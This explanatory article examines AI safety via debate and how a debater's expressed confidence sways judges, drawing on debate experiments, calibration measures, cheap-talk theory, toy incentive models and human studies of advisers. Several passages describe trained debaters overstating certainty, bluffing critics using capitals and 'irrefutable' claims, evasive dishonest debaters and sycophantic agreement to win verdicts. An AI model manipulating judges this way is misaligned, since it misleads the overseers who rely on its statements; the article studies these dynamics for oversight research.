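# Expressed confidence and which answers win in debate

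## Debate, judges and the ways confidence is expressed

In AI safety research, debate is a method for training and supervising AI systems on questions that their overseers cannot answer alone. Two AI systems argue over a question, and a judge who knows less than they do, either a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They observed that people can often recognise good work they could not have produced, such as a robot's backflip, but that some flaws are too subtle for an unaided person to notice. A second AI system with a reason to look for such flaws might point them out.

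Both debaters see the question and state an answer, possibly the same one. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge then decides who won. The game is zero-sum, so a debater gains only by raising its own chance of winning. In one example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can decide the debate by settling the last point in dispute, without comparing everything about the two places. This assumes that a debater with a better objection would have raised it.

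The scheme rests on a hope, which Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is so, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The mathematical support assumes perfect play, in which case a judge limited to polynomial time (roughly, computations that stay feasible as problems grow) could settle any problem in the class PSPACE, while a judge who only checks single answers reaches only NP. In a small experiment, an image classifier had to name a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time on random pixels and 88.9% of the time when an honest and a lying player took turns choosing them. Those players could only reveal pixels, so the result has no bearing on what happens when a debater can choose its tone.

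Debate here is a training procedure in which a model argues against a copy of itself and the verdicts serve as rewards. After training, the model can answer directly, without a debate. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that training a system to be maximally convincing sounds much like training it to deceive, but they argued that the opponent guards against this because it wins by exposing misleading statements. They also wanted judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and shows that the ignorance is justified. For arguments that add up many pieces of weak evidence, they suggested making debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated confidence in it. They said such debates would need testing because people judge probabilistic arguments badly.

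How much a debater's confidence matters depends on whether it sways the judge when the arguments are equally good, whether it tracks the truth, and what debaters learn when training rewards them for persuading the judge. These can vary independently. A judge who follows the more confident speaker, a habit known as the confidence heuristic, does well if confidence tracks the truth and badly if it does not. Training may cause confidence to stop tracking the truth.

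### Debate, consultancy and group discussion

In most experiments, the experimenter assigns the sides, a departure from the 2018 rules. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people, most of them competitive student debaters, argued about science fiction stories that the judge had not read. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one, and each could show the judge short verified quotations. Judges picked the right answer 84% of the time. Assigning sides changes what confidence can mean, because a debater who is told to defend a wrong answer and sounds sure of it is acting. Under the 2018 rules, both debaters could have chosen the answer they believed.

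The same study introduced consultancy to compare with debate. A single adviser argues unopposed for one answer, which is correct half the time. Michael and colleagues doubled the adviser's word limits so that judges saw as much argument per round as in a debate. Judges' accuracy was 74%, lower than in debate. When Michael and colleagues replaced the human experts with GPT-4, they found no difference between debate and consultancy. They suggested that GPT-4 may have been too weak as both a debater and a deceiver. Consultancy is designed to be a worst case of ordinary training on human approval, where a rater hears one fluent system that nobody contradicts.

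*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Brown-Cohen and Kenton, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes training runs in which the two debaters have different jobs. A proposer solves a mathematics problem, a critic attacks the solution, and a language model judges whether the solution is correct. Only the proposer's first answer is used at deployment, so the critic may bluff or lie as long as the proposer still learns to give correct answers. The critic's tone is therefore a problem only when it leads the judge to a wrong verdict.

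The literature also uses "multi-agent debate" for group discussion, which has no separate judge. In the usual procedure, described in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), several models answer a question, then repeatedly read one another's answers and reasoning from the previous round and answer again. After a fixed number of rounds, their last answers are the output. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, distinguishes debate for oversight from debate for producing better answers. Group discussions sometimes include confidence as an explicit number. The prompts in *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) show each model its peers' answers together with a confidence from 0 to 100. Findings about models that yield to confident peers apply only partly to judges, because each model in a group discussion has its own answer to keep or give up, while a debate judge starts without one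 to defend.

### Five things called confidence

A debater can give a numerical probability that its answer is true, as in "I am 80% sure that the level stays the same," or that it will win the debate. The two probabilities can differ. A debater with a bad case and a gullible judge may correctly give its answer a 10% chance of being true and itself a 70% chance of winning. If exactly one debater must win, the two debaters' chances of winning add up to 100%, so if both say 70%, at least one is overconfident, whatever the right answer is.

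Then there is wording. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020), in *Writeup*, a report on debates between people at OpenAI, used this physics question: an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water, and the debaters must say whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. A hedged argument might run:

> I think the level probably stays the same. Floating ice should push aside about its own weight in water, and the air in the bubble weighs almost nothing, so the meltwater would likely fill the gap the ice had made.

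An assertive version makes the same argument:

> The level stays the same. Floating ice pushes aside its own weight of water, and the air in the bubble weighs almost nothing, so the meltwater fills exactly the gap the ice made. This is beyond question.

Both versions give the same reasons, and neither contains a number. A debater defending the wrong answer could just as easily write "this is beyond question". To study such differences, researchers often have a language model score a text's assertiveness. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a prompt that requests a rating between 0 and 1 and gives "This is certainly the case" and "This might be the case" as contrasting examples. Typography can also express confidence. The critics that Brown-Cohen and Kenton trained began to use bold type and capital letters, and to announce catastrophic, irrefutable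 flaws.

A language model also has an internal confidence that its readers do not normally see. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. If it must answer A or B, the probability it gives to "A" measures how settled the choice is. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns against treating token probabilities and stated numbers as interchangeable, since either can be accurate while the other is not. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, often reported higher confidence but were worse calibrated. Prompts that set a confident attitude raised the reported confidence without bringing it closer to the internal confidence.

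Hedges are not a reliable guide to a model's internal confidence either. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) reports that the same expression of doubt accompanies substantially different internal confidence across question sets, often depending on how hard the questions are. Qian shows that an instruction can easily change how much agreement models express while barely changing their positions. In group discussions of opinion questions among 2026 models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, between 71% and 96% of replies reported strong agreement under friendly instructions, compared with 10% to 19% under hostile ones. Yet members ended with the option they had started with in more than 92% of comparisons. In the two models whose token probabilities Qian could read, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, the probability of the chosen option stayed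 close to its maximum even after a peer had objected. However, these opinion questions had no right answer for the models to be confident about.

The judge's own confidence often determines a debater's reward. In the experiments of Michael and colleagues, the judge wrote down a probability for each answer after every round. The judge's final score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability on the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that judges do best on average by reporting their true beliefs. Each debater's score used the same logarithm, applied to the probability the judge gave that debater's answer, so debaters had a reason to persuade the judge.

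Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a steeper reward for debaters built on Claude 2. A debater received the difference between the judge model's raw scores for the two answers, which equals the logarithm of the odds. Raising the judge's confidence in the debater's answer from 60% to 90% increases this reward by about 1.8, and raising it from 90% to 99% adds about 2.4. Under the score that Michael and colleagues used, the same two changes add 0.58 and 0.14. Both methods reward a debater for making an already favourable judge more certain, but only Anthropic's gives a larger increase for the change from 90% to 99%.

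### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Confidence can track the truth in at least two ways. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims are true. For example, eight in ten of the claims that a well-calibrated speaker puts at 80% should be true. Discrimination is how much more confident a speaker is when right than when wrong. The Brier score depends on both. It is the average squared difference between each claim's stated probability and its outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better.

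Suppose three speakers make the same ten claims, of which six are true.

| Claim | True? | Steady speaker | Sorting speaker | Bold speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 2 | yes | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 3 | yes | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 4 | yes | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 5 | no | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 6 | yes | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| 7 | yes | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| 8 | no | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
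| 9 | no | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| 10 | no | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Average when right | | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Average when wrong | | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Discrimination | | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Brier score | | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

The steady speaker is perfectly calibrated because it gives every claim 60% and is right 60% of the time, but nobody could use its confidence to pick out the four false claims. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) use the same case in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* to argue that researchers have paid too much attention to calibration. The sorting speaker is also calibrated (four of its five claims at 80% are true, and two of its five at 40%), but its confidence shows which claims are more likely to be true. The bold speaker knows as much as the steady one, and its Brier score is worse only because it overstates its confidence.

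A judge has to choose between two speakers on one question, and good average calibration over hundreds of other questions does not help unless confidence runs higher on the right side than on the wrong one. This property is called discrimination. A common measure of it, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The steady and bold speakers score 0.5, the same as guessing, and the sorting speaker scores 0.71. Yona and colleagues found values of about 0.70 to 0.85 in published work on factual questions. In their simulation, a model with an AUROC of 0.71 and a 25% error rate would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers to cut its errors to 5% by staying silent when unsure.

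Current models often state high confidence, as a bold speaker would, whether they are right or wrong. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers to mathematics problems from three small open models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the answers came with a confidence below one half, and wrong answers clustered at high confidence along with right ones. When they trained Qwen3-8B with a penalty based on the Brier score, calibration improved but AUROC did not, because the model only shifted among a few high values. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), the baseline model's average confidence was about 0.93 when it was right and 0.84 when it was wrong. A listener could notice that gap by averaging over many answers, but would learn little from hearing a single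 answer at 0.9.

### What Barnes and Christiano wrote in 2020

Stated probabilities caused problems in debate well before anyone trained language models on it. In the free-form physics debates at OpenAI, Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters evaded questions, exploited ambiguous terms and took control of how the judge framed the problem. These tactics have more to do with substance than with a confident tone. Barnes and Christiano took up confidence later that year in *Debate update*, where they considered debaters who have to give probabilities because they are honestly uncertain.

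Barnes and Christiano give the example of a claim with a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever's answer turns out to be closer to the truth, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Training on wins would therefore teach overstatement, even if the judge makes no mistakes and isn't swayed by confidence. Barnes and Christiano proposed scoring debaters with a logarithmic rule instead. Over a hundred such claims, the exaggerator would then gain about 0.02 on each of the 98 that are true and lose about 5.3 on each of the two that are false, ending well behind the honest debater. The Brier score would do little to discourage exaggeration this close to certainty, because saying 99.99% instead of 98% worsens the score by only 0.0004 per claim on average.

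A scoring rule needs an outcome to score against, however, and in a debate the judge's verdict has to substitute for one. The same post is mainly about a class of arguments that are hardest to judge. A dishonest debater builds a long argument with a few false steps hidden in it, and neither side can find them. The honest debater can say only that a flaw probably exists somewhere, and the dishonest one replies that it probably does not. The exchange can look the same to the judge when the argument is sound but complicated and the dishonest debater is the one claiming a flaw. In one pair of honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the largest disagreement over any single step was between roughly 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater, which they thought was "probably unreasonable". The two debaters then differ mainly in how confident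 they say they are.

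## When a judge gains by following the more confident side

A judge who cannot tell which of two arguments is sound might side with the debater who sounds surer. In 1995, J. P. Thomas and R. G. McFadyen introduced this confidence heuristic and used game theory to work out when it makes sense. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the idea with two friends, Ava and Ben, who must choose between two restaurants. Both would enjoy Thai Break more than Pasta Milestone, and both would rather eat together at the worse place than fail to agree and miss the meal. Ben knows nothing useful about either restaurant, but Ava's sister has eaten at both and much preferred Thai Break. Ava will probably state her preference more confidently than Ben, and he does well to follow her even if she never mentions her sister.

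The model assumes that speakers express confidence in proportion to how certain they are, which depends on what they know, and that listeners find confident statements more persuasive than tentative ones. Thomas and McFadyen called the speakers' habit a social norm, while Pulford and colleagues think it may be automatic or even instinctive. Either way, the heuristic works only if most people have the habit. Thomas and McFadyen showed mathematically that, under both assumptions, the pair reliably reaches the outcome both prefer. Game theorists call this a common-interest game with asymmetric information, meaning that one outcome is best for everybody but the players know different amounts about which one it is.

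Suppose, for illustration, that Ava picks the better restaurant 80% of the time, and Ben, who now knows a little, picks it 55% of the time, independently of her. Ava is right and Ben wrong in 0.80 × 0.45 = 36% of cases, and the reverse is true in 0.20 × 0.55 = 11%. Ava is therefore right in 36 of every 47 disagreements, or 77%, so Ben should defer to her. He doesn't know these percentages, but if people who know more sound more confident, he can tell from Ava's manner that he should follow her.

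In these cases, a judge can use a speaker's confidence in place of reasons the speaker cannot pass on. Thomas and McFadyen thought the confidence heuristic applied particularly to such cases. When a problem has a demonstrable answer, a good argument can win even if the speaker doesn't express much confidence. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2019) gives a statistical basis for the heuristic. It defines confidence as the likelihood of being correct, given the evidence and the decision made. In many perceptual tasks, the judgments people express more confidently are also more often correct, so a listener who never learns the right answers can still use confidence as a rough guide to accuracy.

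### Opposed interests and cheap talk

According to Pulford and colleagues, the confidence heuristic does not apply when two people's interests diverge. Their example is a used-car dealer who assures a customer that a car is good for at least five more years. The dealer knows more than the customer, but their interests differ.

The assumption about speakers fails here. Ava has no reason to exaggerate, because if she talked Ben out of a better choice she would eat the worse meal too. But a debater rewarded only for the verdict loses nothing when the judge makes a mistake in its favour. The assumption about listeners may still hold, since a judge can go on trusting confidence out of habit, and exaggeration then helps the debater win. People also exploit this habit in reverse. In *Confidence signalling aids deception in strategic interactions*, some players who knew the answer held it back when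 a partner's mistake would earn them money.

Economists call messages of this kind cheap talk. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) defines it as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable communication. A confident tone has all three properties. Writing assertively takes no more effort than hedging and commits the debater to nothing, and a judge reading the transcript cannot check how sure the debater is.

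Cheap talk can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that it is sometimes credible but does not generally work. Much depends on how far the speaker's interests overlap with the listener's. According to the entry *Cheap Talk* in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, the more biased an expert is, the noisier the information the listener receives. Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, a lecture at MIT, explains that every cheap-talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the messages are uninformative, the listener ignores them, and no speaker can gain by changing them. If the game is zero-sum, or if the speaker always wants the same action from the listener, all the equilibria are uninformative.

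A debater with a fixed answer wants the judge to choose that answer, whether it is true or false. (Debate is zero-sum between the two debaters, not between a debater and the judge.) If some tone made the judge more likely to choose the debater's answer, the debater would use that tone in either case, and it would stop helping the judge tell true answers from false ones.

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to a whole debate between two AI systems with opposite answers to a yes-or-no question. The judge starts with each debater's initial answer and reasoning, and R₀ is the lowest error rate a judge could reach from these alone. Chen and colleagues prove that, in the equilibrium worst for the judge, the best possible judge still has an error rate of exactly R₀ after the debate. The judge can always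 ignore the debate, so the rate cannot rise above R₀. But the debaters' rewards depend on the verdict and not on the truth, so there is an equilibrium in which nothing they say adds to what the judge already knew, and the rate stays at R₀.

This is a worst case. Chen and colleagues accept that competitive debate has other, informative equilibria, and that some experiments seem to have reached them. The proof also assumes no limits on what the debaters can do, so a debater with the wrong answer can match anything its opponent produces. Irving and colleagues reject that assumption for arguments, claiming that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A debater who is right may have a quotation or an objection that the other side cannot answer. The assumption is nearly true for tone, since anyone can write "this is beyond question".

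The proof's judge also reasons perfectly about probabilities, but *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) treats the judge as a fixed part of the game that determines who wins, not as a player with a strategy. Such a judge can do worse than R₀, because if it prefers confident wording, it keeps that preference however much the debaters exploit it. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about real judges, whose weaknesses can make a debate less accurate than one model working alone.

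### What a confident tone is worth to the judge

Two small models make the incentives concrete. Both are original illustrations with invented numbers, not results from the literature.

In the judge's problem, one debater has the true answer and the other a false one, and the judge finds their arguments equally good. Each debater independently sounds sure or hedges. The one with the true answer sounds sure with probability h1, and the one with the false answer with probability h0. The judge sides with the debater who sounds surer and tosses a coin if both sound sure or both hedge.

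The judge is right whenever only the true side sounds sure, which happens with probability h1(1 − h0). The judge is also right in half of the ties, and ties have probability h1h0 + (1 − h1)(1 − h0). Adding the first quantity to half of the second gives

accuracy = 1/2 + (h1 − h0)/2.

Suppose the side arguing for the true answer sounds sure 60% of the time before training for persuasion, and the side arguing for the false answer sounds sure 30% of the time. After training, the figures are 95% and 90%.

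| | Before (0.60 and 0.30) | After (0.95 and 0.90) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the true side sounds sure | 42% | 9.5% |
| Only the false side sounds sure | 12% | 4.5% |
| Tie | 46% | 86% |
| Judge is right | 65% | 52.5% |

Both debaters became more confident, and the judge lost almost all the benefit of following the more confident side. The judge's accuracy depends only on the gap between h1 and h0, which shrank from 0.30 to 0.05. If the true side sounded sure 35% of the time and the false side 5%, the judge would be right 65% of the time, the same as with the first pair. If the false side sounds sure more often than the true side, say 90% against 80%, the judge is right only 45% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin.

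If sounding sure counts as 1 and hedging as 0, the gap is the debaters' discrimination, and the judge's accuracy is their AUROC. The formula also holds when the debaters' tones are not independent, for instance because one copies the other. Copying makes ties more common, but it reduces the probability that only the true side sounds sure and the probability that only the false side does by the same amount. Only the breakdown in the table assumes independence.

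Even after training, a judge with nothing else to go on should side with a lone confident debater. When exactly one side sounds sure, that side is right 78% of the time before training and 68% after, though such debates fall from 54% of the total to 14%. Because the judge still gains by ruling against the side that hedges, a debater with a false answer still has an incentive never to hedge. That incentive disappears only when h0 has caught up with h1, and tone then carries no information about which answer is right, as in the babbling equilibrium.

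### What it is worth to the debater

The second model gives the debater a number to choose. It believes its claim is true with probability q and states a probability p. Winning is worth 1. Each unit of p adds b to its chance of winning, so if b is 0.2, saying 100% instead of 50% makes a win 10 percentage points more likely. The trainers also subtract a Brier penalty with weight L, which they can do if they later learn whether the claim was true. With a for the chance of winning when p is zero, the expected reward is

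a + bp − L[q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²].

Raising p slightly changes this at a rate of b + 2L(q − p). The rate is positive until p reaches q + b/(2L) and negative after that, so the best report is

p = q + b/(2L), or 1 if the sum is larger than 1.

The debater overstates its belief by b/(2L), so the overstatement grows with the judge's preference for confidence, b, and shrinks as the penalty, L, gets heavier. If there is no penalty and b is above zero, the reward keeps rising with reported confidence, so the best report is 1 whatever the debater believes.

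The table uses b = 0.2. The penalty for giving 100% confidence to a false claim is half the value of a win at L = 0.5 and twice the value of a win at L = 2. The last column replaces the Brier penalty with the logarithmic one that Barnes and Christiano preferred, using natural logarithms and a weight of 0.5.

| Belief q | No penalty | Brier, L = 0.5 | Brier, L = 2 | Logarithmic, L = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
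| 0.10 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The top row shows a debater assigned an answer it thinks is probably wrong. With no penalty, it should sound as certain as a debater who is right. With a Brier penalty, every report below the cap is too high by the same amount, so the reports are badly calibrated but still in the right order. A judge who knew b and L could subtract the excess. This doesn't work at the cap, because with L = 0.5, a debater who is 80% sure and one who is 99% sure both report 100%. The logarithmic penalty avoids this problem because it is infinite for a false claim stated at 100%.

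Even a heavy penalty leaves some exaggeration. When b is 0.2, L must be 10 to limit the exaggeration to one percentage point, which makes the penalty for a false claim stated at 100% equal to the value of ten wins. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, but Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, explains that such a rule makes honesty the best policy only for an expert who cares about nothing but the score. An expert who also cares what people do with the forecast has another reason to choose one report over another.

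In Boutilier's example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster about the chance of rain at a civic ceremony. If the reported chance is above some threshold, the mayor will move the ceremony from the park to a banquet hall owned by a relative of the forecaster. Boutilier proposes paying the forecaster by a proper scoring rule and deducting whatever the forecaster gains from the mayor's decision. He proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal for such an expert has this form. In the debater's problem, the trainers would deduct bp from the reward, and the best report would then be q.

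To do that, they have to know b. If they underestimate b by d, the debater still overstates by d/(2L). Boutilier shows more generally that if the decision-maker knows each of the expert's stakes to within δ, the expert can gain at most 2δ by misreporting. In debate training, the trainers know the stake in the verdict because they set the reward. But they would have to estimate how strongly confidence sways the judge, and this could change as the debaters find new ways of sounding sure.

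The more serious obstacle is that all these penalties require a known outcome, as when the mayor finds out whether it rained. In debate, trainers can score claims on questions with known answers, but people want debate most for questions whose answers nobody can check. Trainers could instead score the stated probability against the judge's verdict, but then q in the formula becomes the debater's chance of winning rather than its belief about the truth. Prover-estimator debate, in which one debater must put probabilities on the other's subclaims, is an attempt to reward sensible probabilities without known answers.

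### Track records, rebuttals and discounts

Repeated debates might also discourage exaggeration, because a judge who learns that a debater's confident claims keep failing could stop believing that debater. Without that feedback, the judge can only compare debaters' answers with its own opinions, a method that Pescetelli and Yeung analyse. If the judge is right with probability x and an adviser, independently, with probability y, they agree with probability xy + (1 − x)(1 − y). A judge who is right 70% of the time agrees with an 80% accurate adviser 62% of the time and with a 60% accurate adviser 54% of the time, so a 20-point difference in accuracy produces only an 8-point difference in agreement. For a judge who is right 55% of the time, the difference in agreement is 2 points, so the judges who most need help have the most trouble identifying the better adviser.

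Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people improve on this by giving more weight to an adviser's agreement or disagreement when they feel sure themselves. The method still goes wrong when the judge and the adviser make the same mistakes. An adviser who repeats the judge's opinions always agrees, and so looks better than an independent adviser who is right more often. This gives a sycophantic debater an advantage. Participants in Pescetelli and Yeung's experiments answered before hearing any advice, but a debate judge often forms an opinion from the debate itself, so its agreement with a debater may show only that the debater was persuasive. In self-play, the debaters are copies of one model and share a track record, which might show how reliable the model's confidence usually is but not which copy to believe in a particular debate.

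An opponent could supply some of the missing discipline by pointing out unjustified certainty. Economic theory partly supports this idea. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between interested parties is not generally enough to bring out all the relevant information when the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed. But as Gentzkow and Kamenica restate another result from the same work, all the information does come out if, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known. A debate in which one side has the right answer meets that condition. However, the theorem covers only verifiable messages, which a party can withhold but not fake. These include quotations that the judge can check, but not a debater's certainty.

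An opponent therefore has to attack the claim rather than the tone, and do so more effectively when the claim is false. Take the judge's problem in which the true side sounds confident with probability 0.95 and the false side with probability 0.90. Suppose rebuttals discredit a tenth of the true side's confident performances and half of the false side's, and the judge treats a discredited performance as a hedge. The probabilities fall to 0.855 for the true side and 0.45 for the false side, and the judge's accuracy rises from 52.5% to 70%. If rebuttals discredit half of the confident performances on both sides, accuracy is 51%. The first case is what Irving and colleagues hope for. The second is closer to Barnes and Christiano's hidden-flaw arguments, where a baseless objection and a sound one can look the same to the judge.

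The judge can also learn to discount confidence. Suppose the arguments alone leave a judge 70% sure of answer A, but only the debater for B sounds certain. If tone is evidence independent of the arguments, the judge should multiply the odds for B by the ratio of the first two rows in the judge's table. For the untrained debaters, this ratio is 42/12, or 3.5, which lowers the probability of A to 40% and reverses the verdict. For the trained ones, it is about 2.1, which leaves A slightly ahead. A judge who keeps using 3.5 after the debaters have changed will sometimes reject the better-supported answer by giving tone too much weight.

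Discounting prevents that mistake, but it cannot restore the 65% accuracy that the judge could reach with the help of the untrained debaters' tone. Once every debater sounds certain, the correct multiplier is 1, and the judge can rely only on the arguments. The judge also cannot recognise a debater like Ava, who has good grounds for being sure but cannot show them.

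## Experiments on people who hear, or are paid to show, confidence

In the models of the judge and the debater, listeners lean towards whoever sounds surer. Experiments show that people do this too, at least when they know little else about the speaker. Price and Stone, in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), called this habit the confidence heuristic, unaware that Thomas and McFadyen had already used the term. In each of their three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other overconfident. According to *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), both advisers leaned the same way on every stock, but the overconfident one added 15 percentage points, saying 80%, for instance, where the other said 65%. Both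 were right about 18 of the 24 stocks.

The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments, and Wake Forest University (2001) reported that two thirds would rather hire that adviser. The advisers' confidence affected how knowledgeable they seemed to the students and, in the third experiment, how many correct calls the students thought each had made.

The students received feedback on how the advisers had done, so ignorance does not explain the result. They may have had a defensible reason, because the overconfident adviser came closer to the outcome on the 18 stocks that both advisers called correctly. If the moderate adviser always said 75% and the other always said 90%, the second would be closer on three stocks out of four but would have a worse Brier score, 0.21 against 0.19. A student who counted how often each adviser came closer would choose the overconfident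 one, just as a judge using the same rule would favour the exaggerator in Barnes and Christiano's example.

### From knowledge to confidence to persuasion

Price and Stone's students apparently earned nothing for choosing well and never spoke to an adviser. Pulford and colleagues paid pairs of students to find the right answer together. In their first experiment, 56 students imagined that two witnesses to a crime had each made a computer-generated likeness of the culprit. Each member of a pair received one likeness, and both saw the same nine photographs of suspects. On the key trials, one member's likeness strongly resembled a particular photograph and the other's resembled none of them. The pair could talk for up to two minutes but could not show each other the likenesses. Each earned 40p if both picked the culprit, 20p if both picked the same innocent person, and nothing if they disagreed.

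The students had a lot to discuss about faces, so the second experiment, with 82 students, used a simpler problem. Each pair had to decide which of two shapes was closer in size to a target. One member's target was close in size to one of the shapes, while the other member's was midway between the two. The third experiment, with 78 students, repeated this task with some pairs talking face to face and others typing messages from separate rooms.

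| | Faces | Shapes | Shapes, spoken or typed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence with strong evidence (0 to 100) | 69.7 | 83.9 | 81.9 |
| Average confidence with weak evidence | 57.2 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Pair agreed on the answer the strong evidence supported | 60.9% | 85.8% | 84.8% |
| Pair agreed on another answer | 31.9% | 7.9% | 9.6% |
| Pair disagreed | 7.1% | 6.3% | 5.6% |

In a pilot study, people working alone chose the right face 73% of the time with a good likeness and 7% of the time with a poor one. If two people chose independently at those rates, both would be right about 5% of the time, compared with 61% for pairs who talked. For shapes, the same calculation gives 48%, compared with 86% for pairs who talked. Talking occasionally did harm, since members with a good likeness chose the right face 66% of the time after a discussion, somewhat less than the 73% in the pilot.

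These results support the link from knowledge to confidence and show that better-informed people were more persuasive. They are weaker evidence that confidence made people persuasive, because Pulford and colleagues varied confidence only indirectly, by varying the evidence. A student with a good likeness could also have persuaded a partner by describing the matching ears or eyebrows. The students rated their confidence after the discussion, so a partner's agreement may have raised it. Nobody conferred in the pilot study, and strong evidence still produced more confidence, about 71 for people who chose the right face against 38 for people with poor likenesses who chose a wrong one.

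The typed conversations suggest that much of the signal depended little on assertive wording. Typing worked as well as talking face to face, although partners who typed seldom discussed how sure they were. Instead, the one with strong evidence usually named an answer first, as happened on 73% of trials across the third experiment. People who often answered first were more persuasive whether their evidence was strong or weak. A debate with fixed turns removes this cue. In the same experiment, more dominant and less open people were more persuasive when their evidence was weak, but personality made no significant difference when their evidence was strong.

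### What a mistake costs a confident speaker

In both experiments in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), by Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, a mistake damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it. The British Psychological Society describes a test in which two witnesses gave evidence about a car accident. Participants at first believed the confident witness more. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident one more credible. The mistake had no bearing on the accident, but it showed that the confident witness could be sure of something false.

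MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney followed this up in 2008 with two more experiments in which people chose between opposing witnesses. They concluded that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy until they learn how well a speaker's confidence matches the facts, and then judge the speaker by how well it does. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults discredited badly calibrated informants, but children of five and six did not, although they did take account of confidence and accuracy separately.

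Sah and colleagues tested what happens when listeners cannot easily discover mistakes. Participants estimated strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, received an estimate from an adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body, and could then revise their own. More accurate estimates improved their chance of winning a $100 prize. The advisers were fictional, so the experimenters could set accuracy and confidence separately. Confident advisers expressed 95% confidence on average, and hesitant ones 30%. Sah and colleagues measured influence by how far participants moved from their first estimate towards the advice, from 0 for no movement to 1 for adopting it completely.

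In the first study, 184 participants saw the true weight after each of the first five photographs. Accurate advisers had an influence of 0.84 and inaccurate ones 0.54, while confidence made no significant difference to influence. Confidence did affect participants' ratings of the advisers' credibility. It slightly raised the ratings of accurate advisers and lowered those of inaccurate ones, and advisers who were confident and wrong received the lowest ratings.

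The second study, with 377 participants, varied the feedback. When participants learned for free how accurate the advice had been, confident advisers had an influence of 0.72 and hesitant ones 0.63, a difference that could be due to chance. Without this feedback, confident advisers had an influence of 0.93 and hesitant ones 0.60, and the advisers' accuracy no longer affected their influence. In the debater's problem, this would mean that the judge's preference for confidence, b, is well above zero without feedback and perhaps close to zero with it.

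A third group could buy feedback for one lottery ticket, when a perfect estimate earned two. Confident advisers again had more influence than hesitant ones, 0.77 against 0.54. Participants bought feedback only about 22% of the time, and 35% of those with a confident adviser ever bought it, compared with 53% of those with a hesitant one. Confidence made no difference to influence among participants who bought feedback, but among those who never did, influence was 0.83 for confident advisers and 0.42 for hesitant ones. Since participants chose whether to buy feedback, these two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how careful they were.

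People's opinions of an adviser did not reliably predict how closely they followed the advice. Without feedback, people rated confident, accurate advisers well below identical advisers whose accuracy they could see (3.54 against 4.41), but they followed both about equally closely. So a judge who claims to be wary of confident debaters may still rule for them.

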